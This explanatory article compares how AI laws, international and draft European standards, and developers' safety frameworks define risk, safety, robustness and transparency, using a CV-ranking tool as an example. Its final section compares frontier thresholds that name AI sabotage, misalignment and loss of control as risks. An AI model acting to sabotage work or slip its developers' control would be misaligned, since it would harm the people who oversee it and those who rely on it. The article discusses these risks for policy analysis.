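# Do robustness, transparency and safety mean the same thing across AI standards?

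## The four kinds of document and what their definitions bind

Robustness, transparency and safety are among the qualities that governments, standards bodies and companies most often ask of AI. In everyday use, a robust system keeps working when conditions change, a transparent one lets people find out what they need to know about it, and a safe one does not cause harm. Some AI laws, standards and company policies apply these words to a company's procedures, some to a product on sale, and some to the model inside the product.

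The differences matter most to an organisation that is subject to several regimes at once. A regime here means a law, standard or framework together with whoever checks compliance with it. A firm that has paid for an audit under one regime would like to use the results under another, but it can do so only if both regimes require the same thing under the same name.

Suppose a small software company sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants' CVs. The company did not train the language model inside the tool, but pays a large AI developer for access to it. The model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many tasks, and many other firms build it into their systems. An American customer wants to know whether the company follows the US government's risk framework. Buyers elsewhere ask for an international certificate. An employer in Spain uses the tool to choose whom to interview, so European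 law applies. The model's developer has also published a safety framework, which the software company may be tempted to cite as evidence that its tool is safe.

### Four families

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the NIST AI RMF, in January 2023. It lists outcomes for an organisation to aim at under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). The outcomes concern both the organisation and the systems it builds or uses. Each organisation chooses its own tests and decides how much risk it can accept. NIST does not inspect or certify organisations. If the software company falsely announced that it followed the framework, any consequences would come from disappointed customers or from the law on misleading claims.

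The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These deletions would not change the definitions of robustness, transparency or safety. Published comparisons with other standards refer to version 1.0.

The second family comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish AI standards jointly. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) is a vocabulary. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organisation's policies, roles, procedures and reviews. A company can hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. If the auditor finds a failure, the company has to correct it or lose the certificate, and perhaps the customers who insist on one. Because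 the certificate covers the management system rather than the product, a company could earn it by assessing its risks and following its procedures conscientiously, and still sell a CV tool that ranks people badly.

The EU AI Act is binding law, and its main requirements concern products. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard written to support the Act, places the Act within the EU's product safety system, which also covers toys and machinery. The Act lists hiring tools as high-risk AI systems, which must meet its main product requirements because of their intended purpose. The software company is the provider because it develops the tool and places it on the market. The employer, which uses the tool professionally, is the deployer and has lighter duties.

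The provider of a hiring tool carries out the assessment before sale, without an outside inspector. National authorities check afterwards and can take a product off the market. Fines for breaching these requirements run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act places separate duties on the developer of the general-purpose model, and these are heavier for models that carry systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

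The two companies therefore answer to different supervisors. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office supervises a system built on a general-purpose model only in certain cases, chiefly where the same company or corporate group developed both. Because the developers are unrelated, a national authority supervises the CV tool while the Commission supervises the model. The model's developer holds much of the evidence the software company needs. The amended Article 25 requires the two companies to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and help the developer will give so that the software company can meet its own obligations.

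The fourth kind of document is the developer safety framework, in which an AI company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These frameworks cover models, usually only the most capable ones. The company chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the document. Outside evaluators take part largely at its invitation.

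If a model fails, the consequences are mostly those the company has promised, such as stronger safeguards or a delayed release. Lawmakers have begun to add legal requirements. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and keep to it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Even so, a model could pass every test for help with biological weapons and still rank applicants lower for having foreign names.

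### What a definition binds

A glossary sets no requirements of its own. If the software company uses "robustness" differently from the vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, it confuses its readers and breaches no requirement. A glossary can become binding, however, through another standard. ISO and IEC standards list "normative references", documents whose content counts, wholly or partly, as requirements of the standard that cites them. ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks, lists ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference. Anyone who claims to follow the finished standard will have to use that vocabulary too.

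In a standard that auditors certify against, a definition determines what evidence the auditor will accept. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can include risks to the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Losing a large customer is a risk under the first definition but not the second. The two still overlap, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals and society. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires. It decided against this, citing basic differences in the concept of risk and in the purposes of the two management systems.

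A definition in a law can determine whether a duty exists. When the EU amended the Act in 2026, it rewrote the definition of "safety component" because the old wording risked subjecting too many systems to the high-risk requirements. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A feature that only assists users or improves efficiency does not qualify, unless its failure would be dangerous.

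Yet Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, does not define robustness or transparency. The European Union's 2026 changes to the article added only the new wording on safety components and definitions of small and mid-sized enterprises. The amending regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the legal text, list "poor robustness or accuracy" and a lack of transparency among the risks specific to AI, but they don't define these terms either. Recitals can guide a court's interpretation but create no duties.

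Article 15 of the Act requires the CV tool to have an appropriate level of robustness, and its provider can be fined if it falls short, but the Act gives no measure of robustness. The legislators meant technical standards to provide one.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Those standards are late, and the law has moved to wait for them. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with 2 August 2026 as its general date of application. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began a year before that date, in August 2025. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk requirements were due to apply, postponed them:

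| What applies | Date |
|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The legislators gave the missing standards as a main reason for the delay, along with the slow appointment of national authorities.

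There is also a grace period for systems already on sale. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to private employers without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Software of this kind changes often, so the exemption may not last long, but many tools in use on the first day of application will not have to comply with Article 15.

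### Where the European standards stand

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Companies do not have to follow it. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

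The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the AI standards in JTC 21, a joint committee they created in June 2021. The European Commission has asked them to cover ten areas, and it lists transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately. The deadline moved from April 2025 under the first request to August 2026 under the second, according to a presentation published by the Council of the European Union. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists one finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, as in force since 14 October 2026.

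Robustness and transparency belong to a different project, the "AI trustworthiness framework", numbered prEN 18229 (the prefix "pr" marks a draft). Its structure has changed, so older references to it are now misleading. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry at the German standards body, listed accuracy and robustness together in Part 2. The committee has since given each its own part. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry on the site of an EU-funded programme for standards experts, lists transparency as Part 2 and robustness as a new Part 5. A separate cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers attacks on a system, including inputs crafted to make a model err. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* reproduces the draft's scope, and the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2026), issued its edition in July.

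| Draft | Subject | Position in early December 2026 | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent to enquiry with a draft of May 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft listed with an edition date of January 2027 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project listed without a stage | StandICT.eu |
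| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026, no draft listed | DIN |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Slovenian draft edition of 1 July 2026 | SIST |

National standards bodies and the public can comment on a draft at the "enquiry" stage. Logging and human oversight have clearly reached this stage, but transparency is harder to place. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary concerns transparency, so the title is probably a leftover. DIN dated its human oversight draft September 2026 but released it on 7 August. If it follows the same pattern, a draft dated January 2027 would come out around December 2026, so the transparency enquiry may be opening now.

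Some official guidance still uses the old numbering. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers readers of its robustness guide to prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and Robustness". If the software company's Spanish customer followed that reference, they would find a document about transparency. When comparing these drafts, it helps to cite them by title and date as well as by number.

Robustness is thus the furthest behind of the three terms, and the provider of the CV tool must comply in just under a year. The draft of EN 18286 was at enquiry in 2025, and the standard took effect in October 2026, at least nine months later. At roughly that pace, a robustness draft would have to reach enquiry by about February 2027 to be useful by December.

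CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that now lets the committee skip the usual formal vote on a draft that passes its enquiry. The committee then holds comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves months, but the first edition can contain a definition to which people have already raised good objections.

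### Who writes the definitions and who can read them

NIST's framework and EU law are free online, and developers post their safety frameworks on their own websites. ISO lets anyone browse the definitions in its standards but sells most of the full texts, so a reader can often see how a word is defined but not what the standard requires a company to do. Even the definitions can cost money in the European drafts. DIN sells the logging draft from €90.50 and the human oversight draft from €105.20. A software company can afford that, but the price of the whole series is more of an obstacle for a group representing job applicants. SIST also prohibits reproducing any part of its edition of the cybersecurity draft, which is awkward for anyone who wants to publish a comparison of wordings.

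The makeup of JTC 21 is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members. Of these, 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society, and almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from US companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission cites a questionnaire launched in March 2025 by the committee's own inclusiveness group, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

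Both figures could be right. A consultant whom the campaigners counted with business might well tick "independent" on a form. The questionnaire also covered the working groups, whose members may differ from those on the committee's membership list. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission holds no official statistics.

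In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told the campaigners that it was responsible only for deciding whether to endorse the standards, not for their content or the way the standards bodies produce them. It conceded that protecting fundamental rights through product standards might look like a new challenge. A year later it described a more active role. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers without drafting anything, and in February 2025 Commission staff reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' scope and level of technical detail.

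In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to have consultants disclose their clients. Its argument drew on two judgments of the EU Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that are part of EU law.

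The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. It said it must refuse to release them because doing so would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and added that anyone can review and comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission's reading of the judgment is fair, but it gives the public a right to see the text only after the wording is fixed. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

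The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), closed the case mostly in the Commission's favour. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to open up their procedures, a request she made public on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request is a suggestion, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Their rules still keep working documents internal, including whatever the experts on Part 5 are now writing about robustness.

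## How standards and law define safety

Most standards define a product as safe when the remaining risk is low enough to accept. Two documents can therefore describe safety in nearly the same words and still differ in meaning, because they define risk differently or count different people's losses.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation that applies the standard. An effect is any departure from what the organisation expected, including a positive one, so the possibility that a product will sell unusually well counts as a risk. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), which offers guidance on managing risks from AI, adapts ISO 31000 and keeps its definition. ISO/IEC 42001 uses a shorter version.

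Product safety engineers define risk more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, contains rules and advice for the committees that write safety provisions into standards. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, so a possible benefit is not a risk. Article 3 of the AI Act uses almost the same words. The European Commission's presentation *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024) points out the match and contrasts the Act's definition with the "effect of uncertainty" wording.

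The NIST AI RMF borrows from both traditions. It treats risk as a combined measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and it follows ISO 31000 in counting both good and bad consequences.

| Document | What risk means | Whose losses count |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | The organisation's, and other people's if its objectives include their interests |
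| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Probability of harm combined with its severity | People who suffer injury or ill health, and anyone whose property or environment suffers damage |
| AI Act, Article 3 | Probability of harm combined with its severity | The Act does not define harm, but aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights |
| NIST AI RMF | Probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, good or bad | Individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment |

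Suppose the CV tool ranks applicants with foreign names too low. Of the 20,000 people who apply through it in a year, 2,000 have such names, and 100 of them lose an interview because of this flaw. The software company thinks there is a 2% chance that someone will notice and sue, which would cost it €50,000. Its expected loss is therefore €1,000, and most companies would rank the flaw near the bottom of their list of risks. But an applicant with a foreign name has a 1 in 20 chance of losing an interview, and may well be ranked by the same tool at the next employer.

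The company has estimated the chance of a lawsuit, while the applicants care about the chance of being treated unfairly. Large fines would raise the company's figure, but the company would still multiply them by the chance of getting caught.

ISO 31000 allows the company to reason more broadly. ISO/IEC 23894 suggests fairness as one possible objective, and if the company adopts it, the 100 lost interviews count directly. Under the AI Act, they count regardless of the company's objectives.

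### What counts as safe

Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". An earlier edition, ISO/IEC (1990), defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and people still quote both versions. The difference hardly matters, since the 2014 edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The British Standards Institution still lists the 2014 edition as current (*Safety aspects. Guidelines for their inclusion in standards*, 2014).

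A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, so the tolerable level can change. The ISO/IEC guide advises committees to review it when new technology or knowledge makes further improvements affordable. The guide also warns that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. It recommends avoiding the word where possible, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

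Guide 51 defines harm as injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Under this definition, discrimination by itself is not a safety failure. A lost job interview, for example, is none of these harms. Repeated rejection might eventually make someone ill, and the guide allows for long-term effects on health, but it would be hard to show that one ranking tool was the cause.

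Bias in an AI system becomes a safety defect when it leads to physical harm. Suppose a lift uses a camera to stop its doors from closing on people, and the camera often misses people with dark skin. The unequal error rate is a safety defect because those passengers are more likely to get hurt. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the same reasoning in medical device standards, which encourage manufacturers to include diverse groups in clinical investigations because disparities have physical effects on patients.

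NIST lists "safe" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. NIST took this wording from another ISO/IEC vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, so ISO and IEC have published two definitions of safety. A model that helped someone build a biological weapon, the kind of catastrophic risk that AI developers' frameworks address, would be unsafe under either definition.

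NIST treats discrimination under a separate characteristic from safety, "fair – with harmful bias managed". Its framework lists discrimination against a group and the loss of economic opportunity among its examples of harm, so NIST regards a biased CV tool as harmful but does not call it unsafe.

This affects the evidence a customer receives. Under NIST's Measure 2.6, the organisation demonstrates that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance. Under Measure 2.11, it evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. If the American customer asked only for the safety evidence, the software company could send extensive documentation under Measure 2.6 that included no test of how the tool treats foreign names. Evidence under Measure 2.11 would be much more useful to the Spanish employer, although NIST doesn't specify what result a bias test should reach.

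The fairness section of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may also change. The web edition carries a notice that a revised version is in progress, and the White House's instruction to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion could well affect that section. Anyone who relies on it as evidence about discrimination should record which version they used.

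The phrase "under defined conditions" is also questionable. The company might define the conditions as a recruiter reading every CV and using the ranking only as a guide, but some employers will reject the bottom half unread. That misuse is very easy to predict. Guide 51 and the AI Act both require attention to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. NIST's framework elsewhere asks organisations to anticipate use beyond the intended purpose, but its definition of "safe" doesn't include that.

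The AI Act does not define safety. Article 1 lists health, safety and fundamental rights as separate things to protect, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right not to suffer discrimination. Article 10 also separates them, requiring providers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A biased CV tool can therefore breach the Act without being unsafe in the narrow sense.

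European officials also use "safety" more broadly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, writes in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, including data quality, transparency and human oversight, to guarantee their safety. In this sense, a biased tool is unsafe. The choice of word has little effect on the provider's duty under Article 9, which covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It matters much more when an employer asks for a "safety assessment" and the supplier assumes that this means physical safety.

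Testing the tool for discrimination often requires data whose use EU data protection law restricts, such as applicants' ethnicity. The Act already contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In 2026 the European Union extended it, through a new Article 4a, to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. The Spanish employer is now allowed, but not required, to use such data for its own check if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must keep the information secure and delete it once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

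### Safety components and serious incidents

Two defined terms in the AI Act treat discrimination differently.

The first is "safety component". An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside assessment under EU law. Under the 2026 definition, a component qualifies if it serves a safety purpose or if its failure would be dangerous. A camera that watches the lift doors qualifies because of its purpose. Software that predicts demand to shorten waiting times would qualify only if its failure could endanger someone.

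Providers determine the intended purpose, but the failure test limits what they can describe as a convenience feature. The European Union adds in a recital that AI does not acquire a safety function merely by being inside a regulated product.

The new wording leaves unclear how to treat a quality control system that could damage property but not hurt anyone. The definition in Article 3 covers danger to property, but Article 6 excludes convenience features and the like unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

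Discrimination does not make something a safety component. If the lift used face recognition and often refused to take dark-skinned residents to their floor, that would be discriminatory, and other parts of the Act or other laws might apply. But the feature would be a safety component only if its failure also put someone in danger. The CV tool is not a safety component either. It is high-risk because it is used in hiring, so the 2026 change does not affect it.

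The other term is "serious incident", which determines what providers of high-risk systems must report to the authorities. The 2026 amendment did not change its definition. It covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
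- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlawful discrimination falls under the third item, which omits the word "serious" that qualifies the harms to health, property and the environment. On a literal reading, the unlawful rejection of one applicant because of the tool could be a serious incident, while a minor injury from a machine would not. Authorities may well apply a threshold in practice. Even so, a company that copied its incident procedure from a manufacturer of physical goods, and trained staff to look for injuries, would miss the incidents its own product is most likely to cause.

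### Do ISO/IEC standards protect the wrong people?

In a brief written shortly after the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, the JRC argued that standards for the Act must put the risks to individuals first, whereas existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations that use AI. It saw "fundamental differences" between these tasks. The JRC also objected that ISO/IEC work often focuses on the organisation, while the Act focuses on the product, and that a document containing only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity.

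Josep Soler Garrido of the JRC had made a similar case in the European Commission's presentation that May, naming ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001. He cited their definition of risk, limited attention to products, shortage of firm requirements and gaps in technical coverage.

ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to consider individuals and society whenever they analyse AI risks. A separate clause requires them to have a process for assessing how their AI systems could affect people, to document the results and to use them in the risk assessment. The standard's guidance mentions fairness and human rights among the matters to consider. In 2025, after the JRC's brief, ISO and IEC also published ISO/IEC 42005, which deals entirely with assessing the impact of AI systems on individuals and society. A company that never assessed how its tool affects applicants should fail an ISO/IEC 42001 audit,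 even if it had protected its own revenue well.

ISO/IEC standards therefore do consider individuals. The JRC's claim, however, was about what the standards tend to focus on, and it has more support when we look at what happens after the assessment. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the software company chooses its own criteria for accepting risk. It could record the 100 lost interviews, consider them, and decide that fixing the model would cost too much. An auditor might object if the company's own AI policy promised fair treatment, but the standard sets no limit on how unfair the tool may be. ISO/IEC 42005 doesn't set one either, because it contains guidance, not requirements.

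The AI Act gives the company less freedom. Article 9 requires it to design and develop the system so that the risks it has identified are eliminated or reduced as far as technically feasible. A national authority can then disagree with the company's judgement about the remaining risk.

An ISO/IEC 42001 file can show that the company investigated the tool's effect on applicants, which is useful evidence whatever the certificate's legal weight. The file cannot show that the tool treats applicants acceptably unless the company has also tested the tool and set a defensible limit. The impact assessment is probably the most useful part of the file for the Act, since it should already list people and harms that the Act covers.

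The JRC recommended standards from other EU product safety laws as a reference, but those have traditionally dealt with physical harm. Pouget and Zuhdi give a typical scale for the severity of health and safety harms. "Significant" means serious injury, permanent impairment or death, "moderate" means a minor injury that needs treatment, and "negligible" means no injury or temporary discomfort. On that scale, being wrongly rejected by the CV tool would count as negligible harm. The JRC recognised the problem and said that standards for the Act would have to add fundamental rights to the risk assessment.

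Adding fundamental rights to standards is difficult. The EU Charter contains fifty of them, and Pouget and Zuhdi point out that courts usually decide how serious a violation is and whether it is justified, and that their decisions vary between EU countries. They found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST AI RMF all require organisations to decide which risks are acceptable without giving meaningful guidance on how.

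European standards writers were reluctant to set limits for fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority. Consumer and digital rights groups agreed that such decisions should stay within the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission set the limits. For job evaluations, they wrote, it could decide that a consistent 20% gap in scores between protected groups calls for further investigation. If one group averaged 70 points, an average of 56 for another would reach that threshold. The 20% figure was an illustration, and a smaller gap could still be unlawful.

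### Risk and harm in the draft European standard

The European committee JTC 21 has tried to combine product safety with fundamental rights in prEN 18228, its draft on risk management. The version sent out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk through the probability and severity of harm, as Guide 51 and the Act do. It applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an interference with a fundamental right has to count as a harm. Otherwise, the provider would have no risk to assess. The draft therefore covers discrimination by the CV tool, whether or not it is considered a safety problem.

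The draft's scope also states that it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". In February, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, had reported that the draft covered risks that could affect individuals, organisations, markets and society, and that a revised scope was awaiting approval. By May the committee had adopted the position that the JRC had argued for.

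Much of the draft comes from the medical device field. It takes its definition of a risk management file from the European version of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and adapts its definition of risk management from a related ISO/IEC guide. It also distinguishes a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm. For the CV tool, the hazard might be a record of past hiring that favoured local names. The risk scenario is that the model learns that preference. The hazardous situation arises when an employer draws up a shortlist from the ranking, and the harm is that a qualified applicant loses an interview.

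The provider then has to control the risk in a set order. Guide 51 and Article 9 of the Act both put design changes first, protective measures second and information for users last. ISO/IEC uses this order because, in its experience, built-in measures tend to keep working, while guards fail and people ignore instructions. The software company should therefore try to remove the preference from the model before it adds an alert for diverging scores, and should not rely on a warning in the manual.

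Guide 51 counts damage to property or the environment as harm in itself, but CEN-CENELEC's draft counts it only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Yet the draft's definition of "serious incident", adapted from the Act, includes serious harm to property or the environment without that condition. A provider could therefore have to report an event that it had no reason to consider in its risk assessment, although some property damage may already count as harm under the draft because the Charter protects the right to property.

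The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no levels, which is close to the freedom that critics found in the ISO/IEC standards. It gives providers more guidance than those standards do, with clauses on how to set and update the criteria and an annex on setting them for interferences with fundamental rights. The annex is informative, so it contains no requirements.

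A company cannot make discrimination lawful by setting a lenient acceptability criterion. EU equality law prohibits direct ethnic discrimination in hiring, with narrow exceptions, however small the company estimates the risk to be. Acceptability criteria are more useful for harder cases, such as a tool that favours applicants without career breaks and so disadvantages women on average. Whether such a tool is lawful depends on whether the employer has a good enough justification for using it, which a test score alone cannot establish.

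All of this could still change. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment from 11 September to 11 November. ETUC reported that the committee's draft on quality management failed to win enough support at the same stage and drew 1,288 comments. That draft became a standard in October. The risk management draft also cites prEN 18229-1 under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", although the committee has since moved transparency and human oversight into separate parts. The citation is a normative reference, so the committee will have to correct it before providers can tell which transparency and oversight requirements they must follow.

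## How AI developers' frameworks define safety

The AI Act requires the provider of a CV-screening tool to consider ordinary harms, such as a lost interview. AI developers wrote their safety frameworks for much larger and rarer disasters, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, concerns "catastrophic risks". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, concerns "severe risks", and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm". xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, published its *Risk Management Framework* in August 2025. It covers malicious use and loss of control over AI.

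### Which harms count

| Developer | Harms with a threshold | How severe | Example of a threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No general figure | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
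| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The model gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misalignment | No figure | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | "The appropriate governance function" |
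| xAI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control | More than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage | Grok answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons | Staff who "own" each risk |

Only OpenAI and xAI give general figures for severity, and their figures differ widely. If a criminal group used a model to attack a hospital network and 150 patients died, the death toll would exceed xAI's figure but fall well short of OpenAI's. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so the attack would probably not count as catastrophic under its framework. Google's staff would have to decide what "severe" means.

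The figures describe harm that a model could contribute to, so they can be applied before anyone dies. They matter less for weapons than for cyberattacks, because a model that can help someone kill 150 people with a nerve agent can probably help them kill many more.

The companies also list different harms. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Google has one for manipulation, which it describes as exploratory. OpenAI decided in April 2025 to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). None of the four companies has a threshold for discrimination.

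### Similar thresholds that differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have a threshold for models that help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. To apply it, a company needs a baseline to compare the model's help with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives no baseline for known weapons, but for novel ones it uses a world where the best AI models are those from 2023.

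A fixed baseline prevents a loophole. If a company compared each new model with the chatbots already on sale, it could release a series of slightly better models, and the last might be far more dangerous than the first without any of them crossing the threshold.

When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider that another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic can make a similar argument, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve. In both cases, "acceptable" can mean acceptable given what others have already released, which is a weaker assurance than most readers would expect.

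xAI's criterion measures something else. The other three companies first assess what a model could do without safeguards, then decide which safeguards it needs. xAI tests how often Grok answers dangerous questions with its safeguards in place, and accepts a rate below 1 in 20. A very dangerous model could pass if it refused reliably.

This criterion is easy to check because it is numerical, but the threshold is rather lenient. If Grok answered 4% of restricted questions and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a determined attacker would try more than 20 times.

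The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research differ most:

- Anthropic looks for a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation, and that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. The company must "observe or expect" the doubling.
- Google looks for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so that progress has sped up substantially from historical rates.
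- OpenAI's higher threshold requires either a superhuman AI researcher or improvements worth a whole model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Anthropic, Google and, in part, OpenAI have a separate test for AI that could replace their researchers altogether. For the test based only on speed, Anthropic requires acceleration by a factor of two and OpenAI by a factor of five, while Google doesn't specify a factor. Google's wording also requires the acceleration to have happened already.

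Anthropic has repeatedly had to explain its own version. In April 2026, the company clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of its researchers. The difference is large because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In the policy's example, developers triple their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

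In July Anthropic revised its policy to settle another ambiguity. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as it would be without AI, and it must also be twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Suppose that fastest rate is ninefold a year. A chip shortage would now reduce it to threefold, but AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, since one year now brings what would otherwise take two (3 × 3 = 9), but it does not meet the threshold because it is no faster than before.

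### A threshold met by expectation

The word "expect" determined whether Anthropic met the threshold in November 2026. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

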